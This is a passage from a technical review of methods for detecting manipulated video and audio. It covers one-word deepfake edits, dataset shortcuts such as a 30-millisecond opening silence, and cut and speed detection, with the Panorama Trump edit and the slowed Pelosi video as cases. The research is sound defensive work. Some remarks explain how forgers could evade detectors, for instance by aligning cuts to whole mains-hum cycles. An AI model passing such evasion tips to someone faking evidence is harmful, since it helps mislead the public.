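Deletions were the hardest edits for both models, and much harder when made with SSR-Speech. The new word's meaning made little difference. With a second speech network, F1 on SSR-Speech edits was 93–94% whether the new word meant the opposite of the old one or something similar.

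Fursule and colleagues don't know why deletions are so hard, but they mention the length of the edit, the smoothness of the join and the share of altered slices as possible reasons. The collection may also contain few deletions, since Zhang and colleagues designed it around replaced words. Still, a weakness with deletions would be serious, because deleting "not" is the easiest way to reverse what the minister said.

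### AV-FABLE: separate timelines for sound and picture

Most of these collections consist of short clips of one person talking. AV-FABLE, from October 2026, has 16,650 longer videos of everyday activities such as cooking and sports, typically about a minute and a half long. An AI model picked an event in each video, such as a sound, an action or a spoken passage, and planned a change to it. Generators then produced the new material, and software inserted it into the video.

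Every altered video is paired with an unaltered version that was cropped and exported the same way, which leaves a detector fewer shortcuts. Classifiers given only properties such as bitrate and length had AUCs of at most 54.6%.

Huang and colleagues recorded edits to the sound and to the picture on separate timelines. With a single timeline, a detector that finds the right moment counts as correct even if it labels a sound edit as a picture edit. A fact-checker needs to know which one changed. If the voice was replaced, for instance, they would look for the original soundtrack.

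The table shows results on videos from the same sources and generators as the training data. Average precision covers overlaps from 30% to 70%. All the detectors were trained on AV-FABLE except the prompted model.

| Detector | AUC | Average precision, sound | Average precision, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model, prompted directly | 52.3% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
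| BA-TFD+ | 66.7% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| UMMAFormer, using Qwen3-Omni's internal signals | 89.2% | 89.9% | 79.6% |
| NFSR, using the same signals | 96.0% | 92.2% | 90.4% |

Huang and colleagues' own detector, NFSR, reads the signals inside Qwen3-Omni with one small network for sound and another for the picture. Those signals evidently contain traces of editing that are missing from the model's answers when someone asks it directly. NFSR's average precision over sound and picture fell from 91.3% to 49.1% with generators absent from training.

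These figures don't apply to edits of a single word, because the typical edit in AV-FABLE lasts about nine seconds and the typical speech replacement about seven. Dilution is therefore a much smaller problem there than in the minister's clip.

### Do these detectors compare voice and mouth?

A detector can use both sound and picture without comparing them, by looking for signs of editing in each separately. *LoCC* (2026) describes a localiser that examines only the mouth, without sound, and still reached on LAV-DF an average precision of 91% at 50% overlap and 74% at 75%, not far behind BA-TFD+.

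BA-TFD, the detector that Cai and colleagues published with LAV-DF, does include a comparison of sound and picture. One part of its training loss pulls the lists of numbers representing the two together in real clips and pushes them apart in fakes. But it does this for the whole clip, although more than nine tenths of a typical fake is genuine and in sync. It also pushes them apart when Wav2Lip has already matched the mouth to the new word. The rest of the loss trains the detector to find altered frames in each stream separately, and that part may account for most of the detector's performance.

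The AV-Deepfake1M results offer a way to check. An edit to the sound alone makes voice and lips disagree, and so does an edit to the picture alone, so a detector that relied on comparison should find both about equally well. These are average precisions at 50% overlap:

| Detector | Test without sound-only edits | Test without picture-only edits |
|---|---|---|
| BA-TFD+ | 65.9% | 33.2% |
| UMMAFormer | 39.1% | 68.7% |

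BA-TFD+ did badly when the test included sound-only edits, and UMMAFormer did badly when it included picture-only edits. BA-TFD+ therefore seems to depend mainly on traces of editing in the picture, and UMMAFormer on traces in the sound.

Two detectors in the AV-FABLE tests compare sound with picture. AuViRe, which tries to reconstruct one from the other, had an AUC of 64.9%. ICS-Sync, which checks whether they are synchronised, had an AUC of 59.6%. These scores are weak evidence against comparing sound with picture, since many AV-FABLE videos don't show a speaking face.

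Huang and colleagues also built a version of NFSR in which the sound and picture networks exchange information. When they replaced only the speech in a video, this version's picture network flagged 12% to 15% of the altered videos, compared with 4.6% of the unaltered originals. It may have detected a mismatch between the speech and the picture. A simpler explanation is that every replaced voice in the training data came with an edit to the picture, so the network learned to associate the two.

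The strongest result in favour of comparing sound and picture is still Koutlis and Papadopoulos's 96.3% on AV-Deepfake1M. But their detector was trained on fakes, so it could also have learned the traces that manipulation leaves. A short silence in the collection's fakes also inflates some detectors' scores. SpeechForensics, which was trained only on real footage, did much worse on AV-Deepfake1M.

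Short edits also contain little to compare. SyncNet had to average over many 0.2-second samples to be reliable, and a 0.4-second word contains only two. Wei and Li found that their detector did slightly worse when they shortened the artificial mismatches in its training data from 0.5–1.5 seconds to 0.3–1 second. They think the shorter mismatches gave it too little context to detect them reliably.

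Researchers could test whether comparison helps by replacing words lasting 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds with genuine recordings of the same speaker, so that there are no traces of voice cloning. They would leave the lips alone in half of the clips and redraw them with an unfamiliar tool in the other half. The control clips would have the original word cut out and pasted back in, so that a join alone doesn't reveal the fake.

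Researchers would then test a detector that compares voice and mouth moment by moment against two separate detectors, one for sound and one for picture, with their scores combined. If the first found more of the 0.4-second edits at the same rate of false alarms, the gain would have to come from comparing voice and mouth. Researchers could run a rougher version of this test on AV-Deepfake1M now by reporting separate scores for edits to the sound, the picture and both.

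## Does training on real footage alone generalise better?

Most detectors that find one-word edits were trained on labelled fakes, many of them from AV-Deepfake1M, where the fakes begin with a moment of silence that accidentally gives them away. Detectors trained on real footage alone can't learn this clue, which supporters of that approach count in its favour. It is much less clear that these detectors are more accurate on unfamiliar manipulations, because a detector trained on fakes can improve a great deal once the silence is removed from its training clips.

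### Thirty milliseconds of silence

Smeu and colleagues measured how long each soundtrack takes to rise above a very low volume. In FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, genuine clips start with background noise, while fakes with altered sound and picture start with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence. This silence is shorter than a video frame, and a listener would hardly notice it. Ranking the clips by its length alone gives an AUC of 98.4% on FakeAVCeleb and 98.2% on AV-Deepfake1M.

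The cause of the silence is uncertain. Smeu and colleagues suspect that the fake soundtracks were slightly shorter than the pictures. Results within FakeAVCeleb fit this, since silence perfectly separates real clips from those with a cloned voice over a genuine picture, but reaches only 62.4% when the sound is genuine and the picture altered. Klemt and colleagues found the silence in every FakeAVCeleb manipulation that includes a cloned voice. FakeAVCeleb's fakes also have silence at the end, which gives an AUC above 99%, and a clip's peak volume alone gives 67.6%.

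Research on fake speech had run into a similar problem years earlier, but with the silence in the genuine recordings. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) examined ASVspoof 2019, the standard collection for detecting synthetic voices. Its genuine recordings had longer silences because speech synthesisers usually produce none at the start or end. A small network given only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1%. A detector that treated longer silence as a sign of genuine speech would do worse than guessing on FakeAVCeleb, where silence is a sign of a fake.

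Smeu and colleagues cut the silence from the start of every test clip to see which video detectors depended on the clue. They rounded each cut up to a whole number of frames so that voice and lips stayed in sync. The table gives AUCs for telling real clips from fakes with both sound and picture altered. RawNet2 uses only the sound, and MDS measures the distance between sound and picture.

| Detector | Training | FakeAVCeleb, original | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M, original | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed |
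|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of silence | – | 98.4% | 54.8% | 98.2% | 50.6% |
| RawNet2 | Real and fake | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 88.1% |
| MDS | Real and fake | 90.4% | 73.8% | 99.2% | 54.9% |
| Feng and colleagues | Real only | 95.2% | 95.2% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

The clearest warning comes from MDS, which was designed to detect disagreement between sound and picture. Without the silence, it did barely better than guessing on AV-Deepfake1M, so its original score of 99.2% was not good evidence that this approach works on short edits. The detector from Feng and colleagues scored no worse without the silence, but its score on AV-Deepfake1M was already close to chance.

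Testing on a second collection doesn't expose the problem, because the fakes in both collections start with about the same length of silence. Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection* by giving AV-HuBERT, the speech network that SpeechForensics uses, random weights and training only a simple classifier on its output for the sound. The classifier had an AUC of 97.8% on FakeAVCeleb after training on AV-Deepfake1M, and 92.0% with the two collections swapped. Such scores would normally count as excellent generalisation, but the network had learned nothing about speech. Boldisor and colleagues attribute the scores to accidental clues such as the silence.

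### How AVH-Align works

Smeu and colleagues built AVH-Align to avoid shortcuts of this kind. It combines a fixed speech network with a small one that learns from real clips:

1. As in SpeechForensics, AV-HuBERT processes the mouth and the sound separately. Each run gives 1,024 numbers per video frame.
2. The software joins the sound list and the mouth list for a frame. A network with four layers turns the result into one number, the match score.
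3. Training uses the contrastive formula on 45,000 real clips, with 30 neighbouring mouth frames as the wrong answers.
4. To check a clip, the software reverses the sign of each match score, so that a poor match gives a high suspicion score. It then pools the suspicion scores s₁ to sₙ into ln(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

With this pooling formula, one suspicious frame can raise the score of a whole clip. If every frame of a ten-frame clip has a suspicion score of 1, the pooled score is 3.3. If one frame scores 6 instead, the pooled score rises to 6.1, while a plain average would rise only from 1.0 to 1.5. When Smeu and colleagues used a plain average, the AUC on AV-Deepfake1M fell from 85.9% to 76.8%, but on FakeAVCeleb, where the manipulation lasts the whole clip, it rose from 94.6% to 97.4%. The formula also gives long clips higher scores than short ones, even if nothing is wrong with them.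 If every frame has the same score, a one-minute clip scores about 1.8 more than a ten-second one.

AVH-Align's matching network needs more than one layer. With a single linear layer, its AUC was 51.9% on AV-Deepfake1M and 31.5% on FakeAVCeleb. A linear layer computes one number from the sound and another from the mouth and adds them. The contrastive formula compares one moment of sound with many mouth frames, so the number from the sound is the same for every frame and cancels out. The network therefore can't learn which mouth goes with which sound.

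The choice of speech network matters more than the amount of real footage. Cutting the training set from 45,000 clips to about 8,800 lowered the AUC on AV-Deepfake1M by only 3.4 points. Using a version of AV-HuBERT trained on a smaller collection of talking faces lowered it by 25.6 points, to 60.3%.

### The same network trained on fakes

For comparison, Smeu and colleagues trained a second version of AVH-Align on labelled real and fake clips, without removing the silence from them. This version has the same speech features, matching network and pooling, but its training loss is for classifying clips as real or fake. The next table covers all kinds of fake in the two collections.

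| Detector | Training clips | FakeAVCeleb, original | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M, original | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | FakeAVCeleb, real and fake | 99.2% | 99.2% | 69.0% | 63.6% |
| Twin | AV-Deepfake1M, real and fake | 77.5% | 70.8% | 100.0% | 83.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | Real only | 84.5% | 84.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| SpeechForensics | Real only | 98.8% | 98.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
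| AVH-Align | Real only | 94.6% | 94.6% | 85.9% | 83.5% |

AVH-Align scores higher than the twin on the collection that was new to the twin, by about 20 points in one direction and 24 in the other. This is the main evidence that training on real footage alone generalises better.

In its scores for individual frames, the twin always rated the first frame as fake, and when it also found the actual edit, it scored the edit much lower. AVH-Align's scores rose during or just after the altered stretch, and its AUC for telling altered frames from genuine ones was 77.7%. It also gave high scores to some genuine stretches. Smeu and colleagues think the collection's software put voice and lips slightly out of sync there when it separated and recombined sound and picture.

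On the official AV-Deepfake1M test set, which still has the silence, the twin scored 99.9%, a detector using only the length of the silence scored 98.4%, and AVH-Align scored 85.2%. A fact-checker who chose software by these scores would pick a tool that detects the silence.

### Where the lead disappears

The twin trained on AV-Deepfake1M scored about the same as AVH-Align on that collection after trimming, 83.1% against 83.5%. RawNet2 scored 88.1%, but that figure covers only fakes with altered sound and picture, and it can't detect an edit to the picture alone.

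Training on real footage alone doesn't guarantee good generalisation either. SpeechForensics and the detector from Feng and colleagues scored 68% and 54% on the same trimmed clips. Boldisor and colleagues found an even wider range with a method that learns to predict each frame of a real clip from the frames before it and treats large errors as suspicious. On AV-Deepfake1M, its AUC was 90.6% with AV-HuBERT's features for sound, 56.6% with those of another speech network, and 46.1% with AV-HuBERT's features for lips. Even with an untrained network, it scored 75.4% on FakeAVCeleb, probably because an unusual silence also departs from normal footage. Training only on real clips therefore reduces the influence of clues such as silence but doesn't always remove it.

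The twin differs from AVH-Align in more than its training data. Its loss doesn't require it to compare voice with mouth, and its score doesn't seem to depend on doing so. A version with a single linear layer, which can only add evidence from the sound to evidence from the picture, scored 83.2% on trimmed AV-Deepfake1M, the same as the full network. The gap between the two detectors could therefore come as much from AVH-Align comparing the streams as from its training without fakes.

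Another weakness is that AVH-Align's real clips come from AV-Deepfake1M's training set, whose footage comes from VoxCeleb2, the interviews behind both test collections. New speakers made little difference, since AVH-Align scored 85.2% on the official test set, where nobody from the training clips appears. But the genuine test clips still come from the same kind of interviews on the same website. AVH-Align also scored a reassuring 86.3% on AVLips, a collection of fakes with redrawn lips made from other footage. It failed badly on TalkingHeadBench, which contains fakes from newer generators. Wei and Li measured an AUC of 28.5% there, so it usually rated the fakes as better matched than the real clips, as it had with the webcam recordings in BabelFake. A detector trained only on real footage can't depend on the marks of particular generators, but it can still depend on how closely sound and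 picture match in that footage.

### Trimming the training clips as well

Smeu and colleagues trimmed only the test clips. The twin had learned to rely on a clue that the trimming removed, so its low scores combine the loss of the clue with the harm of having relied on it. Müller and colleagues' results on fake speech show how much these two effects can differ in size. One detector's equal error rate rose from about 7% to 8% on untouched recordings to 35.3% when they trimmed only the test recordings, and to 27.3% when they trimmed the training recordings too.

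Separating the effect of trimming silence in training from its effect in testing takes four measurements, one for each combination of trimmed and untrimmed audio. Elabid and Arar (2026) made all four in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, using a fixed speech network with a separate classifier on each of its 12 layers. For classifiers trained on untouched recordings, trimming the test audio raised the equal error rate at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 points. On unfamiliar recordings of public figures, trimming lowered the error at layers 3 to 5, but only for classifiers that had also trained on trimmed audio. A single before-and-after comparison could therefore show trimming either raising or lowering the error.

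Wei and Li made the missing measurement for the twin model. They tested Smeu and colleagues' trained versions on trimmed clips, then retrained the twin on clips without the opening silence.

| Detector | Training clips | FakeAVCeleb | AV-Deepfake1M | AVLips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | AV-Deepfake1M, silence kept | 71.2% | 83.0% | 48.6% |
| Twin | AV-Deepfake1M, silence trimmed | 94.7% | 99.2% | 87.9% |
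| Twin | FakeAVCeleb, silence kept | 99.1% | 63.5% | 96.1% |
| Twin | FakeAVCeleb, silence trimmed | 99.9% | 57.7% | 98.3% |
| AVH-Align | Real only | 94.6% | 83.5% | 86.6% |

After training on AV-Deepfake1M without the silence, the twin matched AVH-Align on FakeAVCeleb, did slightly better on AVLips and did much better on AV-Deepfake1M. The silence apparently caused most of the 24-point lead in the original comparison. Trimming may not explain every change, because the two versions of the twin come from different training runs and Wei and Li also added thousands of real clips to the FakeAVCeleb training set, but the rise from 71% to 95% is large enough to matter.

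AVH-Align keeps its lead in the other direction, where the twin, trained on FakeAVCeleb, scores only 57.7% on AV-Deepfake1M. The length of the edits probably explains this. A detector that has learned to find a fraction of a second of altered speech can also catch a clip that is fake throughout, but training on wholly fake clips doesn't teach it to find one altered word.

Boldisor and colleagues found the same pattern with a classifier that gets no audio and so can't use the silence. It takes only lip features from the pretrained network BRAVEn and is trained on real and fake clips. Trained on AV-Deepfake1M, it had an AUC of 98.8% on FakeAVCeleb and 96.7% on AVLips. Trained on FakeAVCeleb, it reached 98.9% on AVLips but 66.3% on AV-Deepfake1M. Their best detector trained only on real clips, which checks whether voice and lips are in sync, scored 96.3% on FakeAVCeleb and 87.3% on AV-Deepfake1M.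 It was more consistent, but the lip classifier trained on AV-Deepfake1M beat it on FakeAVCeleb.

Developers can train on fakes and still avoid this particular shortcut. Klemt and colleagues started each training clip at a random point in the video, so the clips seldom included the opening silence. They then tested SIMBA on genuine pictures with a cloned voice, a group they had withheld from training. A version trained on clips that always started at the beginning scored nearly 100%, but only 53.7% after the silence was trimmed. The version trained with random starts scored 93.9% before trimming and 92.6% after. Random starts also worked on DeepSpeak, a newer collection in which clips with redrawn lips had a weaker version of the same clue.

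Klemt and colleagues trained detectors on FakeAVCeleb and tested them on DeepSpeak, and also did the reverse. LipForensics and RealForensics, which learned from fakes and use only the picture, had the best average scores. They beat the detector from Feng and colleagues even though the researchers counted them as guessing on every clip in which only the voice was fake. But both collections contain mostly altered pictures and include fakes made with Wav2Lip, so the result is weak evidence of how these detectors would do on a replaced voice.

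Random starts and trimming remove a clue that researchers have already found. Training on real footage is appealing because it also protects against clues nobody has noticed yet, and these results don't contradict that.

### Making fakes from real clips

A compromise is to train on fakes made from real clips. This gives the detector examples of manipulation without the artefacts of any particular generator, and each fake has the same microphone, speaker and compression as a genuine clip.

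The main version of Wei and Li's method, AVPF, uses their shifted faces, shifted sound and single-frame splices as its only fakes. On trimmed clips it compares with AVH-Align as follows:

| Detector | FakeAVCeleb | AV-Deepfake1M | AVLips | TalkingHeadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVH-Align | 94.6% | 83.5% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| AVPF | 97.8% | 89.2% | 97.6% | 77.8% |

AVPF also beat the otherwise identical model trained on trimmed AV-Deepfake1M clips on the two collections that were new to that model, by 3 points on FakeAVCeleb and almost 10 on AVLips. AVH-Align and AVPF both learned from 50,000 VoxCeleb2 clips, so AVPF's gain over AVH-Align comes from the artificial fakes. The face shift contributed most. Without it, the average over the first three collections fell from 94.9% to 81.2%.

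The comparison slightly favours AVPF, because its standard settings are the ones that did best on those same three collections. With a face shift of one or three frames instead of two, for example, the average was about two points lower. Shifting the sound also means converting it to a spectrogram and back, which could leave a trace that genuine clips lack and become a new shortcut. This probably matters little here, because leaving out the sound shift lowered the average by less than a point. TalkingHeadBench is the more independent test, and the improvement there is by far the largest, though 77.8% is still a weak score.

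*SAVe* (Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of artificial fake. It takes two randomly altered copies of the same frame, for instance with slightly different colours, and blends part of one into the other. One detector is trained on frames with the whole face blended, another on frames with the lips blended and a third on frames with the lower face blended. A fourth, which works like AVH-Align, checks whether voice and lips are in step. SAVe converts the four scores to a common scale and averages them.

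They tested it on lip-redrawn fakes from FakeAVCeleb and from LipSyncTIMIT, which was made with five lip-redrawing tools. The last row is for a picture-only detector trained on labelled fakes.

| Detector | FakeAVCeleb | LipSyncTIMIT | LipSyncTIMIT, lightly compressed | LipSyncTIMIT, heavily compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-face blending | 100% | 85% | 80% | 49% |
| Voice and lips | 96% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
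| SAVe (all four) | 99% | 96% | 97% | 77% |
| LIPINC-V2 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 76% |

Heavy compression removes the picture traces that the three blending detectors rely on. Their scores fall to about 50%, and averaging them with the check of voice against lips lowers the result from 98% to 77%. Combining detectors helps only when the extra ones still work on the clip, and they may not after a platform compresses it.

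The 98% is unlikely to hold elsewhere. The voice-and-lips detector learned from the genuine videos in LipSyncTIMIT, which has only 202 of them, showing 43 people. When Shahzad and colleagues trained it there and tested it on all of FakeAVCeleb, the AUC was 85%, or 66% if the training videos were heavily compressed. Even so, it can detect a cloned voice over genuine pictures, which the blending detectors can't. It scored 94% on such videos after training on the other collection, while the blending detectors scored about 50%, as expected when the picture is unaltered. Blended frames would therefore be no use against someone who replaced only the minister's voice.

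### Separating the causes

The published comparisons change several things at once, including the training fakes, the silence in the clips, the source of the real clips and whether the detector has to compare voice with mouth. A decisive experiment would train three versions of the same detector, using one set of real footage and one fixed speech network. One version would learn from the real clips alone, one from real clips and artificial fakes, and one from real clips and fakes from several generators, including both whole-clip and one-word edits. All three would have to compare voice and mouth moment by moment, so that this requirement couldn't explain a difference between them. Every training clip would start at a random point.

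The test clips should come in matched pairs of real and fake, as in AV-FABLE from Huang and colleagues. Pairing doesn't remove the texture that a generator leaves in the altered stretch, but a detector can fairly use that texture as evidence.

New generators and new sources of real footage then need separate tests. One test should use new generators with familiar real footage. If the first version keeps its score there and the third version's score drops, training on real footage alone does generalise better to new manipulations. The other test should use familiar generators, with real footage from webcams, phones or another platform. AVH-Align's results on BabelFake suggest that the first version would do poorly on this test. Results for both tests should include false alarms at a threshold fixed beforehand.

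## What can detect a cut, a reordering or a change of speed?

Even a lip check that could detect fakes from every generator would pass a clip that someone had only cut, reordered or slowed down, because the voice still matches the speaker's mouth in each passage. If the editor cuts sound and picture at the same point, the delay between them doesn't change at the join, so a detector that looks for irregular delays misses the cut.

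Slowing a clip's sound and picture together keeps them in sync. At 75% of normal speed, each mouth movement and its sound last a third longer, and a lag of 80 milliseconds in the original grows to 107 but stays constant. Detection therefore depends on marks at the joins, signs of unnatural speed or a comparison with the full recording. In the two cases below, the comparison mattered most.

### The Panorama edit of Trump's speech

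On 28 October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC programme Panorama broadcast *Trump: A Second Chance?*. It included 12 seconds of Donald Trump's speech to supporters on 6 January 2021, shortly before the storming of the Capitol. The words seemed to follow one another, but they came from these places in a speech of nearly 71 minutes:

| Order in the programme | Words | Place in the speech |
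|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We're going to walk down to the Capitol" | In a passage that starts at 14:52 |
| 2 | "and I'll be there with you" | In the same passage, but a few seconds earlier |
| 3 | "And we fight. We fight like hell" | In a passage that starts at 69:30 |

The wording and times come from Trump's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed in his defamation suit against the BBC. This is one party's account, but PBS also describes three quotes from two sections of the speech. If the complaint's transcript is right, the edit reordered the speech as well as cutting it. The edit also left out a sentence at 15:48, in which Trump said the crowd would march "peacefully and patriotically".

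The full speech was public all along, but the edit drew little attention for a year. BBC chair Samir Shah wrote in a letter published in November 2025 that the BBC's editorial standards committee had discussed the edit in January and May 2025. Some members were concerned, but the committee took no formal action, partly because few viewers had commented. Then a memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the committee, leaked to the press. More than 500 complaints followed, and the director-general and the head of BBC News resigned.

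Viewers who know a speech well may notice an edit sooner. According to The Anglo-Celt's *BBC accused of misleading viewers on Trump speech*, Trump's former chief of staff Mick Mulvaney objected to a similar BBC edit two years before Panorama's because he knew the "fight like hell" line came later in the speech.

### The slowed video of Nancy Pelosi

The slowed Pelosi video lasted about three minutes and came from a conference on 22 May 2019. A Facebook page posted it the same day, and the Washington Post exposed it the next day. The television network C-SPAN had recorded the event, so journalists could play the original and the slowed version side by side, as the Associated Press (2019) did. Associated Press reporters had also followed the event and thought Pelosi spoke coherently.

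Sources differ on how much the Pelosi video was slowed. In Nichols's *After doctored Pelosi video, expert warns of unchecked 'misinformation campaigns'* (2019), the digital forensics expert Hany Farid said that someone had slowed it "by about 75 percent". The Washington Post's analysis, which TribLive reprinted, put it at about 75% of the original speed, and Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show House Speaker Pelosi Drunk As A Skunk* (2019) likewise gives a slowdown of about 25%. The 25% figure is almost certainly right, since a 75% slowdown would leave the speech at a quarter of normal speed, and nobody would have taken that for genuine.

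Slowing a recording to 75% of its original speed without correcting the pitch would lower the voice by about five semitones, which most listeners would notice. The Post's analysis suggested that someone had corrected the pitch to hide this.

Valverde (2019), in *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech*, asked three forensics specialists to examine the clip. Two found signs of stretched sound, and the third, Matthew Stamm, found repeated frames whose number and placement were unlikely in an original video. Slowing a video can produce repeated frames because the same footage has to fill more time. At 30 frames per second, three seconds of footage has 90 frames. At 75% speed it lasts four seconds and needs 120 frames, so basic software shows every third frame twice.

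The experts told Valverde that proving deliberate manipulation was harder than hearing a difference, because poor streaming or encoding can also change how a recording sounds. Frames that repeat in a regular pattern are better evidence of manipulation than a few scattered repeats, because a poor connection tends to freeze the picture at irregular moments. Software that blends neighbouring frames into new ones would leave no exact repeats.

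### Joins in the picture

When an editor removes part of a speech filmed by one camera, the speaker's head, hands and gaze usually jump from one frame to the next. At 25 frames per second, a head that takes half a second to move 10 centimetres shifts by less than one centimetre per frame. A shift of five centimetres in a single frame almost certainly means a cut or missing frames. Compression blurs fine detail but hardly affects a jump of that size.

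An editor can easily hide the jump, however, by covering it with a shot of the audience, switching to another camera, or cutting between two moments when the speaker's head is in nearly the same place. Some editing programs can also generate a few frames to smooth the movement across the join. Broadcasters use all these techniques in honest reports to avoid ugly jumps.

### Joins in the sound

Sound can reveal a join even if the picture hides it. A cheer may break off in the middle, the echo of a word may be missing, or the background noise may change. *Audio Splicing Detection and Localization Using Environmental Signature* (2014) presents a method that looks for a change in the room's sound. The method held up under MP3 compression at bit rates above 16 kilobits per second, and most online video compresses sound less heavily than that. But the real recordings joined for the paper came from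 different speakers in different places. A cut within one speech has the same voice, room and microphone on both sides, so it may be harder to detect.

Mains hum can reveal a cut. A recorder that runs on mains power picks up a faint hum from the electricity supply, at about 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. *Digital Audio Tampering Detection Based on ENF Spatio-temporal Features Representation Learning* (2022) belongs to a line of research on detecting sudden breaks in this wave. At 50 cycles per second, removing 2.013 seconds takes out 100.65 cycles, so the wave jumps ahead by about two thirds of a cycle at the cut. Removing exactly 2 seconds takes out 100 whole cycles, and the hum continues smoothly. A forger who knows this can hide the break by moving one end of the cut by at most a hundredth of a second.

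The hum is also often missing. A phone running on its battery may not record any, and telephone codecs remove most sound at such low frequencies. *Point to the Hidden* (Moussa, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) calls the hum "fragile" and argues that methods built on a single feature are of little use to police analysts, who can't choose which recordings they receive. Moussa works at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office.

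The detector SigPointer learns from spliced speech which clues reveal a join. It divides a recording into half-second steps and describes the sound of each step with 279 numbers. The network then picks out the steps that contain joins, one at a time, until it selects a marker that means there are no more.

For training, the researchers made hundreds of thousands of artificial recordings, 3 to 45 seconds long, each by joining pieces of one person's speech. Software simulated the rooms, which could be the same or different on either side of a join. It then added noise and compressed many of the recordings as MP3 or with a telephone codec. The test used 30,000 new recordings made from another speech collection, with up to five joins each.

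The score is the number of joins that appear on both the software's list and the true list, divided by the number of different positions on the two lists combined. If the joins are at seconds 2 and 5 and the software marks 2 and 7, the lists share one position out of three, so the score is 33%.

| Recordings | Right half-second | Right two-second block |
|---|---|---|
| One join | 52% | 73% |
| Five joins | 39% | 61% |
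| All, with none to five joins | 52% | 70% |

The best earlier system scored 42% on all recordings at half-second precision. SigPointer also stayed ahead by an average of 8.4 points on recordings compressed up to five times, which roughly imitates a clip being saved and shared repeatedly. These are respectable results, since a join between two pieces of one person's speech offers few clues. But SigPointer would still often miss a join or mark the wrong place, and it was tested on joins from simulated rooms, not real speeches. Crowd noise could make a join easier to find if a cheer breaks off, or harder if it drowns out the join.

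### Signs of changed speed

The pace of speech is a weak clue to a change of speed. Someone who normally says four syllables per second says three in a clip slowed to 75%, but a tired or careful speaker might do the same. Comparing the clip with the same person's other speeches helps, though it can't rule out that she was unwell that day. A falling object is a better clue, though few speeches include one, because gravity fixes how long the fall takes. A pen takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or 0.60 seconds in the slowed clip.

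Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Fast and Slow*, trained software to judge speed from the picture alone, using the sound to find training examples. In videos with their original soundtrack, the pitch jumps where an editor changes the speed, which gave them more than 8,000 labelled moments without anyone watching the clips. The detector was 92% accurate at recognising such changes. It looks for a transition between speeds, so it would miss a clip that plays slowly from beginning to end.

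The researchers built a second network to estimate the speed itself. In training, the software plays a clip k times faster, and the estimate should be k times larger. The loss is [log f(fast clip) − log(k × f(clip))]², where f is the network's estimate. If the network rates a clip at 0.8 of normal speed and the doubled version at 1.6, the loss is zero. If it rates the doubled version at 1.2, the loss is 0.08. Since this loss depends only on the ratio between the two estimates, they added some videos of known speed.

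The speed estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.6 for human experts and 3.3 to 4.8 for two earlier methods and a general-purpose AI model. The Pelosi clip differed from normal speed by a factor of only 1.33, so even the experts' typical error was larger than the manipulation. Errors may well be smaller near normal speed, because the tests were designed for extreme slow motion. Still, the tool is useful for sorting slow-motion footage but too imprecise to support an accusation that someone slowed a speech by a quarter.

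### Aligning a clip with the full recording

Most of these problems disappear if the full recording can be obtained from the organiser or a broadcaster, or found by searching for an earlier copy. Software can then match each short stretch of the clip to the original, using the words or a fingerprint of the sound. Cuts, reordering and changes of speed show up as changes in the difference between each stretch's position in the original and its position in the clip.

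Suppose the minister's original lasts ten seconds, with the words "If parliament ends the subsidy" from second 1 to second 3 and "we will raise fares in May" from 3 to 5:

| Version | Seconds in the clip | Seconds in the original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 throughout |
| Condition cut out | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| | 1 to 3 | 3 to 5 | +2 |
| "Parliament voted last night, and we will raise fares in May" | 0 to 2.2 | 6 to 8.2 | +6 |
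| | 2.2 to 4.2 | 3 to 5 | +0.8 |
| Slowed to 75% | 0 to 13.3 | 0 to 10 | Falls steadily to −3.3 |

A rise in the difference between the original recording's timestamps and the clip's means that the editor removed something, and the size of the rise is the length of the missing part. A fall at a join means that the editor reordered the footage, and a steady drift means a change of speed. Matching the sound and the picture to the original separately would also reveal genuine speech laid over footage from another moment.

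This works even when the editor has hidden every join, or when the clip simply stops early and has no join. It should also survive compression much better than the search for hum or room noise, because a compressed clip normally keeps its words. Repeated phrases complicate this. In the Panorama passage, Trump says "we're going to walk down" four times within seconds, so a transcript alone may not show which instance the editors used, but the sound normally will.

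If the "full" recording used as the reference is itself an edited upload, the software will not list what its editor removed. A summary can't replace the full recording either. Ball, writing in The New World, found that Prescott's memo had itself altered Trump's quotes and made them sound milder.

### Most cuts are harmless

News footage is routinely edited, so a perfect cut detector would flag nearly all of it. A two-minute report that changes shot every five seconds has 23 cuts. Editors also remove pauses and false starts from interviews and reduce an hour-long speech to two sentences for the evening news. Sports programmes show goals in slow motion without deceiving anyone. Braun and colleagues left tampering detectors out of their review of misinformation research because such software tests whether someone altered a video, not whether its message is true.

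GroundLie360, the collection that Yang and colleagues built from Snopes fact-checks, uses the label "temporal edit" for cuts that distort the order of events or create a deceptive story. Detection is difficult because the videos can also contain ordinary cuts, which software has to tell apart from the deceptive ones.

FakeMark is a system built from two general-purpose AI models. One program lists every scene change, and a vision model then chooses the misleading ones. In tests, about 6% of the videos it flagged for a deceptive edit had one, and it found a third of all videos with such an edit. When it had to mark the exact place of the edit, about 1% of its marks were right.

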